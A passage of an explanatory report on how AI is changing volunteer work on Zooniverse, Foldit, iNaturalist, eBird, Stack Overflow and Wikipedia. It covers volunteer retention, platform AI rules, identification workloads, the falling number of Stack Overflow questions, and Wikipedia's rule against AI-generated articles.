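MICO explained this by comparing the task to gambling, where rare and unpredictable rewards keep people playing. One volunteer likened it to "panning for gold". Another gave a different explanation in a comment on Zooniverse's summary of the results. She said her eyes and patience gave out sooner when every picture held tiny animals on a wide plain. The best design depends on which explanation is right. If people need a rest, easy pictures of zebras would work as well as blanks, but if they enjoy the hunt, they need some pictures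 with nothing in them.

Random assignment makes this good evidence that the mix of pictures affected how long people stayed. But Bowyer had to discard almost two thirds of the sessions, many because visitors saw ordinary pictures while the software was preparing their set or after they had finished it. That could have removed more short visits, or more long ones, from some groups than from others. Longer visits also aren't necessarily more useful. In the 80% group, only one picture in five has an animal, so if every picture took equally long, those visitors would have to stay five times as long as the group with no blanks to identify as many animals. Blanks take less time than pictures with animals, but they still take some.

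A project therefore shouldn't keep all its blanks just because people like them, but it should expect to lose some volunteer time when it removes them. It may lose beginners in particular, since they can get an empty picture right on their first day. On this evidence, a real museum might lose some volunteers if it gave them only its hardest beetles.

### Zooniverse's rules on AI

In September 2026 Zooniverse published an AI Ethics Framework that deals with the same problem. It warns research teams that giving easy tasks to machines may narrow who can take part, because the remaining tasks need more skill. It advises teams that do this to offer newcomers a clearly labelled way in, such as training tasks. Zooniverse co-founder Fortson and her colleagues had already listed "citizen science without (meaningful tasks for) citizens" among the field's ethical worries. They noted that AI can also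 make volunteers' tasks too simple.

Training also has a drawback, however. *The training–discovery paradox* (Ogunseye, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) examined 206 discoveries that volunteers made on Zooniverse and two wildlife platforms. Volunteers who had learned explicit rules made 151 of them, of which 19 (13%) were unexpected, compared with 25 of the 45 (56%) made by untrained volunteers. The best-known unexpected discovery came from Hanny van Arkel, a Dutch schoolteacher who noticed an odd smudge in a Galaxy Zoo image in 2007. It turned out to be a glowing cloud of gas of a kind astronomers had not seen before.

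This comparison is weak evidence on its own, because most of the trained people were on Zooniverse and most of the untrained ones recorded wildlife, where surprises may be more common. So Ogunseye and colleagues also ran an eye-tracking experiment. People who had learned explicit rules looked 34% less often at features the rules did not cover. If machines leave volunteers only the tasks that require training, volunteers may become more accurate but worse at noticing things nobody asked them to look for. A program that sorts images into fixed categories can easily miss those things too.

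Volunteers had some influence on the framework. They had raised concerns about AI by email and on Zooniverse's message boards. With money from the Kavli Foundation, a science charity, Zooniverse held four online workshops in the second half of 2025 for volunteers, project leaders and outside experts. Before each workshop, it sent a survey to its whole email list. The first three surveys drew more than 1,000, 1,400 and 1,300 responses (Burgess and Blickhan, 2026, *A New AI Ethics Framework for Zooniverse*).

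The volunteers' main worry was that AI would damage the quality of the data. They also mentioned privacy and the environment, and their feelings ranged from excitement to mistrust. Most thought volunteers should never use AI to help them classify, or only for very specific tasks. Zooniverse now forbids using AI this way unless a project permits it, because researchers come to the platform for human answers. Burgess and Blickhan say the surveys were meant to guide the discussions, not to study volunteers' opinions. People with strong views were probably more likely to answer, and even 1,400 respondents are a tiny fraction of three million volunteers.

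The resulting rules are mostly about openness. A team must state on its home page whether it uses AI, explain how and why, and separate the tasks that involve AI from those that don't. Zooniverse checks this before it launches a project. A team may lose some volunteers by disclosing its use of AI, although Fortson and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Galaxy Zoo volunteers preferred by a wide margin to work alongside machines when given the choice.

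Volunteers have gained the right to know when a project uses AI, and they can leave if they dislike it, but researchers still choose the questions and decide whether to use a model. Leaving puts pressure on a team only while it needs the volunteers, as the gradual disempowerment argument would predict. Volunteers also have little control over what happens to their labels, because projects normally have to publish their data within about two years of launch, and a company could then train its own model on the labels. Still, Zooniverse consulted its volunteers about AI when a third of its projects were already using machine learning. A platform that cared only about their labour might have started to ignore them by then.

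### What Foldit's players achieved

A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. In the 2000s the biochemist David Baker ran a project that used volunteers' computers to predict these shapes. A screen saver showed the protein folding, and some volunteers wrote to say that the computer was doing a poor job and they could do better, as Baker recalls in *Protein designer David Baker*. In 2008 his group and its collaborators released the game Foldit, which let them try. Players pull and twist a protein on the screen, and their score rises as its shape becomes more physically plausible. On Haklay's scale of involvement, these volunteers moved up from the bottom level, lending computing time, to solving the problem themselves.

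Foldit had attracted 50,000 players by about 2010, according to HHMI, the medical research institute that employed Baker. In 2011, players took no more than three weeks to work out a good model of an enzyme from a retrovirus, the family of viruses that includes HIV. Scientists then refined it into a complete structure, Graber reported in *Online Gamers Help Solve Protein Structure*. In a 2016 contest to fit a protein to experimental data, 469 players competed against two trained crystallographers, 61 students and two computer algorithms. The players produced the most accurate model, according to ZME Science.

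Foldit players also designed proteins that do not exist in nature. Scientists made 146 of these designs in the laboratory, and 56 folded properly, according to *Recent advances in de novo protein design*. This work required players to invent something, not just pick an answer from a menu.

### Foldit after AlphaFold

In 2020 AlphaFold 2, an AI system from DeepMind, predicted protein shapes far more accurately than any rival in the field's main contest. Foldit helped inspire it. In *Congrats to the 3 Nobel Prize in Chemistry winners*, beta_helix recounts that Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had played the game as a young researcher and was struck by what players could do by intuition. Hassabis, his colleague John Jumper and Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

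AlphaFold ended the need to predict the shapes of natural proteins by hand, but by then Foldit had largely moved on to design. At first AlphaFold helped designers. In 2021 Foldit let players submit their designs to AlphaFold and see whether the predicted shape matched the one they intended. In *The AlphaFold prediction tool in Foldit*, a staff member, bkoep, calculated how this would have helped with 148 earlier designs, 56 of which had succeeded in the laboratory. Testing only the designs with an AlphaFold confidence of at least 80% would have kept 50 of the successes and raised the success rate from 38% to over 60%. Later AI could design proteins as well, and the design puzzles ended "as AI-based designs took over", according to *What Scientific Impact Has Foldit Had So Far?*.

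Players now do two main kinds of scientific work. One is repairing published protein structures that contain mistakes. In *Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers*, Petrides, Joosten and colleagues (2025) gave players 58 poor structures and ran the best result for each through PDB-REDO, an automated system that corrects such errors. In 43 cases this produced a better overall structure than running PDB-REDO on the published version. The structures were more physically plausible, but their fit to the experimental data improved significantly in only four cases and worsened significantly in four others. Some of the winning solutions came entirely from scripts and automated tools, so machines may eventually take over much of this work too.

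PDB-REDO's database holds over 180,000 structures, and a little over 70 of them come from Foldit. That is about one in 2,500, though Foldit deliberately takes on structures that automated repair handles badly.

In the other kind of puzzle, players design small molecules that might become drugs. *Drugit* (Scott, Smethurst and colleagues, 2025) describes ten rounds in the winter of 2021–22, in which players looked for molecules that would attach to a particular human protein. The players produced about 6,500 compounds. Software and professional chemists cut these to a shortlist of 19 and changed some of the designs. One molecule attached to the protein as its designer had planned, but only weakly. The paper lists many players by name as authors, but the experts set the goals, adjusted the scoring between rounds and decided which ideas to test.

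Nobody has published a recent count of all active players, but the available figures are small. In 2020, Baker spoke of several hundred people playing at once. A year later, bkoep wrote that most recent science puzzles had fewer than 100 active players at a time. 333 people opened at least one of the drug puzzles, and 160 contributed a new compound. The number of compounds per player halved with every 17 places down the ranking, so the top 17 players produced about half of the compounds. One player, Galaxie, had the best solution in 10 of the 58 repair puzzles. Foldit's *Electron Density Reconstruction 163* (2026) shows that Galaxie was still in the top ten when the series reached its 163rd puzzle in March 2026.

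The small numbers probably have other causes besides AI. Most of Foldit's science puzzles already had fewer than 100 players when it introduced the AlphaFold tool, before AI had taken over design. Hard games also tend to depend on a few devoted players. Eterna, a similar game about RNA, has had about 100,000 players but relies on a core of 30 to 40, according to the podcast episode *Thomas Karagianes*. But AI did remove the tasks Foldit was best known for, and the ones that replaced them are more specialised.

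Foldit also has few sources of new tasks. When a model learns to recognise zebras, Zooniverse can offer volunteers another team's project on penguins or parish records, and they can start within minutes. Foldit needs scientists with a suitable molecular problem and a laboratory to test the answers. A newcomer with no scientific background, hikerguy62, asked in *Is FoltId still useful to scientists?* whether people could still make a difference now that AI had advanced so far. A staff member said yes and described the two kinds of puzzle, but added that any others would depend on which collaborators Foldit could find.

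## Wildlife recording: iNaturalist, eBird and automatic sensors

Wildlife recorders can find new problems to work on without a scientist's help. Anyone walking through a wood in May could find a beetle that nobody has recorded there before, and a program in a data centre can't do that.

According to *Effective Data Collection Approaches for Citizen Science in Biodiversity Research*, volunteers make up 87% of the people who monitor species in Europe, and amateurs discovered or rediscovered over 60% of the animal species newly described there since the 1950s. In the UK, volunteers' counts of butterflies and plants feed into official statistics, according to *Counted by citizens* by JNCC, which advises the government on nature conservation.

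### From a photograph to a research record

iNaturalist, a nonprofit platform, covers every kind of living thing. A user photographs a wild organism with the app, which adds the time and place, and an AI model suggests likely species. The user accepts a suggestion or picks a broader group such as "Fungi", and other members add their own identifications. Once the community agrees on a species, the record becomes "research grade" and scientists can use it, as Scientific American's *Why iNaturalist Users Freaked Out over a Google AI Grant* explains. That takes at least two identifications, with about two thirds of them in agreement.

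The model learns from these identifications. A species can be included once people have supplied about 100 photographs and 60 observations of it, according to iNaturalist's *Updated computer vision model and geomodel with over 1,000 new taxa* (2026). The January 2026 version covered 112,613 species and other groups, a third more than the version Loarie (2024) announced in *New Computer Vision Model (v2.11) with 1,256 new taxa*. But volunteers have recorded more than 550,000 species, so people still have to name about four fifths of them without the model's help. Scott Loarie, who co-founded iNaturalist and now runs it, said in Mongabay's *Connecting one million nature observers to the species around them* (2018) that the model combines naturalists' expertise and does not replace them.

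A user's identification counts as much as an expert's, even when the user has only accepted the model's suggestion. In *Taxonomy strike*, a post on the site, a coral specialist who was often the only person checking coral records called this "a profoundly bad policy". If one user misidentifies a coral and an expert identifies it correctly, the record stays undecided until someone else who knows corals identifies it. If two beginners accept the same wrong suggestion, the record can reach research grade although neither recognised the animal, and the mistake may enter the training data for the next version of the model.

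Mistakes in iNaturalist's research-grade records seem fairly uncommon overall. The platform asked volunteers to recheck a sample and estimated that 95% of these records are accurate (*We estimate the accuracy of Research Grade observations to be 95% correct*). The regional figures are much less certain. Three errors made up 6.25% of the Asian sample, which means it held only 48 records.

eBird, run by the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, asks for more than single sightings. Birdwatchers submit a checklist of the species they noticed, with the time they spent and the distance they walked. If they list everything they could identify, scientists also learn which birds they did not find. When software flags an unlikely species, a volunteer reviewer may ask for a photograph or description.

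The same laboratory makes Merlin, an app that has identified birds by sound since 2021. It turns the phone's recording into a spectrogram, a picture of how the pitch changes over time, and a model trained on labelled recordings matches the picture to a species. eBird asks people to confirm Merlin's suggestion for themselves before they report a bird. This matters more on eBird than on iNaturalist because many eBird sightings have no photograph or recording for others to check.

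### More observers, and too few identifiers

In 2017, around the time iNaturalist introduced AI suggestions, its *We’ve reached 150,000 observers* reported six million observations. By June 2025, iNaturalist had 3.7 million users and 250 million observations. Its *A Community for Naturalists* now lists over 300 million observations and more than 7,000 papers that cite the data. The 150,000 observers and 3.7 million users aren't strictly comparable, because some users may never have posted an observation.

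AI is only one possible reason for it. The City Nature Challenge, a contest each spring between cities to record the most wildlife, shows another. The National Biodiversity Network (2025), a British wildlife-data charity, published the contest's results.

| Year | Cities | People | Observations | People per city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | about 1,000 | 19,800 | 500 |
| 2017 | 16 | 4,000 | 125,000 | 250 |
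| 2019 | 159 | 32,000 | 963,000 | 201 |
| 2022 | 445 | 67,200 | 1.7 million | 151 |
| 2025 | 669 | 102,945 | 3.3 million | 154 |

The number of people taking part had already quadrupled by spring 2017, before the AI suggestions arrived. Since 2022 almost all the growth has come from new cities, with about 150 people in each. An app that names plants for beginners may have made it easier for new cities to join, but so may better phone cameras and the organisers' publicity. Recording has also grown outside the contest. The Biological Records Centre's *BRC Science Review* reports a rapid rise over the past decade in users of iRecord, a British recording site.

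By June 2025, about 430,000 iNaturalist members had identified other people's records, roughly one for every nine users, and a small core does much of the checking. In *Blog Post Discussion*, a thread on the iNaturalist forum, one identifier put the shortfall at about 400,000 community identifications for every 800,000 new observations.

In December 2025 iNaturalist surveyed members who had each made at least 2,000 identifications, and nearly 2,500 replied. WA Naturalists’ Club's *iNaturalist in Action* (2026) summarises their answers. Most enjoyed the work, and the most common score was 8 out of 10. Their main complaint was blurry photographs, followed by the large number of records and the time they spent correcting the AI's suggestions.

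Another forum user noticed that few respondents were recent arrivals. About 230 had joined in each year from 2020 to 2023, but only 150 in 2024 and 75 in 2025. This could mean that the site is failing to replace its experts. However, the figures for the most recent years would have dropped even if recruitment had been steady, because someone who joined in mid-2025 would have had to identify about 12 records a day to qualify for the survey.

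AI could do some of the identifiers' routine work. A plant specialist in the same thread spent more effort deciding whether plants were wild or cultivated than naming them, and *Automated detection of wild and cultivated plants in citizen science records* (2026) addresses that task. But making the app easier for observers can also bring in more records for the same few experts to check.

### Whether the apps teach people species

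The survey gives some evidence that people learn by identifying. The most popular reason for doing it, with 1,522 votes, was to become a better naturalist. But respondents had each identified thousands of records, and many had joined before 2020, so we can infer little from their answers about a walker who only uses a phone to look up a flower's name.

Either outcome is plausible for that walker. Merlin can name a bird while it sings, as an experienced friend might, and a beginner who then looks for the bird may remember the song. Another beginner may just wait for names to appear on the screen. Counts of users don't show which happens more often. A fair experiment would randomly give some newcomers the app and others a field guide, then test everyone months later without a phone. Researchers have run similar experiments on skill loss in other kinds of work.

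iNaturalist's suggestions originally gave a name without an explanation. In 2025 the organisation set out to add the explanation, and many of the people who could have written it were furious.

### The dispute over generative AI

On June 10, 2025, iNaturalist announced a $1.5 million grant from Google's philanthropic arm to build tools with generative AI. It planned a tool that would explain to users why the model had suggested a species and how to distinguish that species from similar ones. The announcement implied that the tool would draw on comments identifiers had written for other members over the years. iNaturalist wanted a working demonstration by the end of 2025.

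Users objected in large numbers, and some threatened to delete their accounts. Many disliked the energy, water and mining that generative AI requires, and thought it strange for a nature organisation to support it. Others feared that it would invent identification tips. One user who worked in the technology industry wrote in *What is this* that such errors were "incurable". Another worry was that authoritative-sounding explanations from a machine might lead people to value professional taxonomists less, even though the machine had learned from experts' work.

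The strongest objection was about invented tips. If the image model misidentifies a beetle, an expert can see the photograph and correct it, but a made-up rule for telling two beetles apart could mislead a beginner on every later record, and the beginner might pass it on.

iNaturalist apologised for communicating badly. It said that it would not replace human identification or give Google special access to users' data, and that it would drop the demonstration if it harmed data quality or had outsized environmental effects. Some users remained dissatisfied, since these promises did not make clear whether or how it would use generative AI.

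iNaturalist released the demonstration in December 2025. It contained tips for about 150 species and other groups, based on the comments of about 30 prolific identifiers, and none of the tips appeared on the main site or in the apps. According to one user in *Exploring New Ways to Learn from iNaturalist’s Community Expertise*, a forum discussion of the release, those identifiers had volunteered. The same user would have been shocked by a version without an opt-out. Another expected the tool to become compulsory eventually, having seen other companies do that.

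Somebody in the discussion also asked why the site didn't simply show the identifiers' comments as written, and another user pointed out that the demonstration already linked to them. One identifier recognised their own comments in the summaries and thought others would now consider this use before writing detailed explanations. Another refused to check the summaries because they regarded that as labour. Few people seem to have sent feedback on the summaries, which is a problem for a tool that needs experts to catch its mistakes.

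The identifiers heard about the grant only after iNaturalist had accepted it, and they did not stop the project, but they did get public limits on what it could become. They had leverage because without them iNaturalist would have far fewer research-grade records and less data to train its image model. This fits the gradual disempowerment argument, although a nonprofit that cares about its members might have listened anyway. In the same month as the release, iNaturalist started its first "ID-a-thon", a drive to get more people identifying.

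### Cameras and sound recorders

Automatic sensors could reduce the need for observers as well as identifiers. A camera trap takes a picture when something warm moves in front of it, and a sound recorder can run for weeks in a tree. Both used to produce more material than anyone could review. In wildlife tracking, AI has cut the time this takes from months to days, according to Washington State Magazine's *Quick, Spot the Animals* (2026). EHN's *Artificial intelligence reshapes wildlife research but raises concerns about lost field experience* describes researchers using AI on recordings of the common nighthawk, a bird people rarely see because it is active in the dark.

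A 2019 review by the ecologist Kevin Darras and his colleagues found that sound recorders detected at least as many bird species as the usual survey method, in which an observer stands at a fixed point and counts. Small surveys could still be cheaper with a person, however, and the review did not compare recorders with thousands of volunteers who go wherever they like.

Volunteers choose where to record, which leaves large gaps in coverage. Taghipour (2026), in *How Much of the Forest Do Citizen Scientists Actually Record?*, divided Iran's Hyrcanian Forest into squares ten kilometres wide and mapped 1,700 research-grade iNaturalist records from 2015 to 2025. Annual records rose from 48 to 386, but 56% of the squares had no records from the whole period. Fifteen people supplied 69% of the records. Of the factors Taghipour examined, only elevation independently predicted the gaps. The odds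 that a square had any records fell by 8% for every 100 metres of elevation, and so by more than half over 1,000 metres.

Sensors could fill some of those squares. Snapshot Serengeti used 225 cameras to cover 1,125 square kilometres. At that density, one empty Hyrcanian square would need 20 cameras, and someone would have to carry them up the mountain and replace their batteries. The cameras would record deer and leopards but miss nearly all the plants, fungi and insects. An app could instead send volunteers to the empty squares. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, describes apps that find under-recorded places and use competition to attract people to them. Volunteers would fill more of the map, but software would have more influence over where they went.

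Identification can also fail once a camera is in place. In May 2026, a camera trap in Colombia photographed a small marsupial, *Metachirus myosuros*. A general-purpose AI model identified it as a raccoon relative not found in Colombia, even though it had the location and a description of the animal. A Colombian expert corrected the mistake, according to Kyoseva's *New study maps where AI species identification fails* (2026). One case cannot establish an error rate, and models built for camera traps may do better, but noticing this mistake required someone who knew the local mammals.

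### Stefano Mammola's argument

The ecologist Stefano Mammola thinks AI could make people who know animals and plants in the field more valuable. In *Will AI inadvertently push a natural history renaissance?*, Mammola (2026) notes that AI now automates the coding and statistical modelling on which many ecologists have built their careers. An automated analysis is still only as good as its data, so once analysis is easy, expert observation becomes the scarce resource. Naturalists, whom he jokingly calls "endangered", may then recover "if institutions act".

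The condition matters because universities could respond to easier analysis by analysing the same data more often. *INQUIRE-Search* (2025) presents an AI search tool that finds new information in photographs people have already uploaded, such as which species interact. This makes old observations more useful, but it also lets researchers publish new findings without anyone recording new observations.

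Recent history also suggests that scarcity won't be enough. Sun (2026) observes in *Thirty years after “The Naturalists Are Dying Off”* that field-based natural history lost support in the same decades that ecologists built global databases and better models. Sun wants long-term money for fieldwork, specimen collections and taxonomy, and wants universities, funders and journals to give this work more credit.

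Mammola's argument is most convincing for organisms that sensors cannot detect and for skilled observers. A retired teacher who can tell two hundred species of moss apart is much harder to replace than someone who photographs garden birds. Having a rare skill doesn't guarantee influence, though. Because volunteers work for nothing, an institution can badly need their records and still feel no pressure to pay them or ask what they would like to study.

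### Whether recorders choose anything

In *Gendered citizen science infrastructures*, Chang (2026) examined 165 active ecological projects in the UK, which has one of the oldest traditions of amateur recording. Most followed the contributory model, in which volunteers supply data for a study someone else designed. Established organisations dominated, and the projects focused disproportionately on conspicuous species and life on land. An amateur interested in marine worms may therefore find few projects to join and have little chance of changing the priorities of the others.

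Chang also interviewed 14 women who took part. Besides recording, many trained newcomers, coordinated volunteers and ran outreach, often without much recognition, and they became experts through informal routes. Fourteen interviews are too few to show how common this is across the country, but they show that counting records misses some of the work that keeps projects running. AI that identifies species does not do that work. People who train newcomers can also influence what a group looks for, whatever the project's official design.

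According to the National Biodiversity Network's *Increasing inclusivity in biological recording*, most British recorders are white, well educated, older and relatively affluent, so the people with even this much influence are not representative of the public.

Recorders on iNaturalist decide by vote which records reach research grade, but the organisation sets the voting rules and decides when a new AI model goes live. Fortson, Shanley and colleagues (2026), in *Grand Challenges for the Convergence of Computational and Citizen Science Research*, want communities to have "real agency" over such decisions about AI and over how their data are used.

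Occasionally people also choose the problem. In California, local volunteers organized through iNaturalist to protect newts and other amphibians migrating across a busy road, without needing a research team to design a project first.

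## Volunteer-written reference sites: Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

Volunteers who write reference sites are more exposed to AI than people who record wildlife. They mostly write down what somebody already knows, and a chatbot trained on their text can give that knowledge to readers who never visit the site. On Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, people now ask about 99% fewer questions than in 2022, while activity on Zooniverse has grown over roughly the same period. Wikipedia has also lost readers, but there is little evidence so far that AI has reduced its number of editors.

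### How fewer visits could lead to less public text

Both sites recruit contributors from among their readers. A programmer searches for an error message, finds an old answer on Stack Overflow, comes back to ask something new, and may later answer other people's questions. A Wikipedia reader notices a wrong date and corrects it. If these people get answers from a chatbot, or from the AI summary above Google's search results, fewer of them see the site and fewer start to contribute. The site then gains less new text and becomes less useful, so more readers leave. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, has warned that fewer visits may mean fewer volunteers and donors, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*.

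Chatbots also move answers out of public view. Anyone with the same problem can find a Stack Overflow question years later, and other users can correct the answers. As Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) point out in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, nobody else can check a private conversation with an AI system or search for it afterwards. The company that runs the chatbot may still learn from the conversation, but its competitors and the public can't.

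### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release

Stack Overflow opened in 2008. Users vote on questions and answers, and the person who asked can mark one answer as accepted. The archive holds roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers under open licences, and AI companies have used it heavily as training data.

The best-known study of what happened next, now mostly of historical interest, is *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024). It compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites that the researchers expected ChatGPT to affect less. Two were programming sites, the Russian-language Stack Overflow and the Chinese site Segmentfault, chosen because ChatGPT was not officially available in Russia or China. The other two were for mathematics, which early ChatGPT was bad at.

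They used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose weekly posts fall from 100 to 72 on Stack Overflow and from 100 to 90 on the other sites. Holidays and other shared events presumably explain the fall to 90, so the estimated effect of ChatGPT is the further fall from 90 to 72, or 20%. The actual model was

log(posts) = site effect + week effect + β × treated,

where "treated" is 1 for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 0 otherwise. The estimate of β was −0.163, which means that posts fell by 1 − e^(−0.163), or 15%, on average over the first six months. Its standard error allows anything from about 5% to 24%. The effect grew as more people adopted ChatGPT and levelled off at around 25% by the end of April 2023.

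This is fairly good evidence that ChatGPT caused the early fall, because posting on the five sites had followed similar paths beforehand. Some people in Russia and China used ChatGPT anyway, which would make the true effect larger than the estimate. But the estimate would also include the effect of any other problem that affected only Stack Overflow in those months. The method stopped working after mid-2023, when better models reached the comparison sites too, so nobody can attribute the rest of the decline, which was much larger, to AI with the same confidence.

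| Period | New questions on Stack Overflow |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

These counts come from the site's public database, as reported in PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026). The busiest month was March 2014, with 207,204 questions. The database leaves out deleted questions, so the actual totals for older months were higher.

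The number of contributors must also have fallen sharply. In the year before ChatGPT, about 927,000 people posted at least one question or answer, according to Kim and colleagues. In the first seven months of 2026, at most 12,322 people can have asked a question, and fewer if anyone asked twice. More people may have answered or edited, and the old answers may still have many readers.

### Which questions disappeared

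Stack Overflow lost good questions as well as bad ones, which makes the decline more serious. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues looked at the votes each post had received after five weeks and found that the proportion of questions with negative scores barely changed. Experienced users also posted less. Relative to the comparison sites, posts fell by about 22% among users with 1 to 100 earlier posts, 15% among those with more than 100, and only 8% among first-time users. A parallel study, *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, instead found a sharp fall among new users, and the two teams have not resolved the disagreement.

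Votes show whether people liked a question but don't measure its difficulty. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to sort 54,600 Python programming questions by difficulty, after testing it against human judgments. Basic questions fell from 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 7% three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. Basic questions declined mainly in popular topics, where chatbots had the most text to learn from.

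The number of advanced questions probably fell too, though by less than the number of basic ones. Han and colleagues found that questions across 30 programming languages were about 80% below their earlier trend after three years. If Python's total fell by the same amount, basic questions ended up about 96% below trend and advanced ones about 28% below. Both declines were probably larger, since questions about widely used languages such as Python fell faster than average.

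Easy questions let beginners start contributing to Stack Overflow. Someone who learned how loops work last week can answer a question about loops, but not one about a rare database fault. Han and colleagues warn that beginners may be losing this way to start.

AI did help some people start answering. Kim and colleagues found that users who had mostly asked questions before ChatGPT's release wrote more answers on average afterwards, and that their answers read more like ChatGPT's. But the share of their answers that askers accepted fell by about two percentage points, while the share for established answerers rose by about two. The average number of answers rose even though 4,506 of the users who had mostly asked stopped answering altogether and only 611 started. Some of those who stopped would have done so anyway, because the study selected people who had been active the year before. AI seems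 to have made answers easier to write but not to get accepted, so established users kept their epistemic authority.

### Causes older than ChatGPT

Stack Overflow was declining before ChatGPT existed. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the decline to around 2014, although yearly totals stayed above two million until 2017. According to the same newsletter's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?*, moderators closed duplicate and off-topic questions, and from 2018 more and more users complained that newcomers could hardly ask anything. PPC Land mentions research on 968 posts by new users, 49% of which were closed, got no response or were downvoted without explanation.

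By a rough calculation, this older decline accounts for about a third of the drop in questions since 2022. Between 2016 and 2022, the number of questions fell by about 141,000 a year. If that had continued, people would have asked about 912,000 questions in 2025, but they asked fewer than an eighth of that. Something new must explain the rest of the drop, and AI is by far the most likely candidate.

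The causes probably also reinforced each other. A beginner whose last question was closed within minutes had a good reason to try a chatbot that would answer anything. A friendlier site might have kept more of its users, though probably not most of them.

### Wikipedia's readers

Nearly 90% of Wikipedia's visitors have historically arrived through Google, according to the Wikimedia Foundation. Its draft plan for 2026–27 describes this traffic as in "structural decline". PPC Land reports that human traffic fell by 8% in a year, while total visits rose because visits by automated programs that collect web pages grew by more than human visits fell.

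An outside estimate from the analytics company Similarweb is much higher, at a 23% loss between 2022 and 2025. The Signpost (2026), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers, published that figure in an article whose author doubts that AI summaries are the main reason and suspects a generational change.

The clearest evidence that AI took readers away concerns Google's search summaries, called AI Overviews. Google made them standard in the United States in May 2024 but not in Germany or France until 2025. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compares search-engine visits to about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with visits to the same articles in German and in French. After May 2024, visits to the English articles fell by 5.5% relative to the German ones and 4.8% relative to the French ones, a loss of about 100 million visits a month.

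Comparing the same articles across languages is a strong design, because a topic that goes out of fashion should lose readers in every language. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, since a comparison with Japanese gave a fall of 17%. The effect on people who saw a Google summary was probably larger than 5%, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States and Google did not show a summary for every search.

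Chatbots seem to have drawn readers away from particular articles too. Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, the model behind the early ChatGPT, write its own versions of 2,206 popular and fairly new Wikipedia articles. They compared views of the half it matched most closely with views of the other half (*Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*). In their first six months, the closely matched articles received about 29,000 fewer views a month than the comparison predicted.

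However, views of the articles that GPT-3.5 imitated well hardly changed after ChatGPT's release. The gap opened mainly because the other articles gained readers. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so the articles it imitated badly were probably more often about recent events. A busy year for news could have made them more popular even without ChatGPT.

### Wikipedia's editors

The second half of the loop, in which fewer readers lead to fewer editors, is harder to find in the data. Lyu and colleagues estimated that the well-imitated articles received about seven fewer edits a month in their first six months, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The effect was close to zero for articles more than ten months old. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) compared several language editions before and after ChatGPT's release and found no significant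 change in the number of editors in most of them.

English Wikipedia had been losing editors for 15 years by then. Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues analysed 18 billion edits from 2001 to July 2025 in *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026). Monthly edits to articles peaked around 2007 and have since fallen by 55%, while the number of people making them has fallen by 69%. The most active 1% of editors now do a larger share of the work on articles.

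New registrations have fallen too, from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025, The Signpost reports. Most of the usual explanations have nothing to do with AI. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026) lists increasingly complicated rules, quality controls that hit newcomers hardest, and a community that became less welcoming as it matured. It also describes an experiment on German Wikipedia that gave randomly chosen newcomers a symbolic award. The award raised the share who were active the following month from 35% to 42%, so how a site treats beginners can matter as much as a technology that draws them away.

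Reeves and colleagues also looked for an effect of ChatGPT. Editing of policy pages dropped immediately relative to editing of articles, but they found almost no lasting change in the trends. Because they used articles as the comparison, they could not tell whether article editing had changed.

Wikipedia may have held up better than Stack Overflow because its editors can write without being asked. An expert on Stack Overflow has nothing to answer when programmers stop posting questions, but someone who cares about medieval bridges can keep writing about them with fewer readers. AI also helps some people edit. *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025), an interview study, describes a newcomer whose first language was not English and who used ChatGPT to proofread contributions, as well as experienced editors who used it to work on unfamiliar topics.

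Fewer readers could still lead to fewer editors over time. Editors who joined ten years ago don't leave because Google changed its results page, but the people who might have replaced them may never start editing. Studies that end a year after ChatGPT's release would be too short to show this.

### Wikipedia's rules on AI-written text

Wikipedia's more immediate problem has been too much text, because anyone can now produce a plausible article in a minute. Preprint servers, which publish papers before peer review, have had similar trouble. By early 2026, reports about AI-written text were overwhelming English Wikipedia's editors, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. On 20 March, the editors adopted a rule against using language models to generate or rewrite articles.

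The rule has two exceptions. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) explains that editors may ask a model to suggest basic corrections to their own writing, provided they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. This still allows the newcomer's proofreading. Editors may also use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia if they know that language well enough to check the result. German-language Wikipedia has a broader ban, which almost two thirds of participants supported, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

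Enforcing the rule takes work. Some people naturally write like a chatbot, so editors may not restrict anyone for style alone. TechYes' *Wikipedia ai generated article ban* (2026) quotes the guidance, under which editors should consider whether the text meets Wikipedia's content policies and what else its author has recently edited. In practice, somebody has to open the sources. If an AI-written article has 30 citations and each takes two minutes to check, a volunteer needs an hour to check an article that took a minute to generate.

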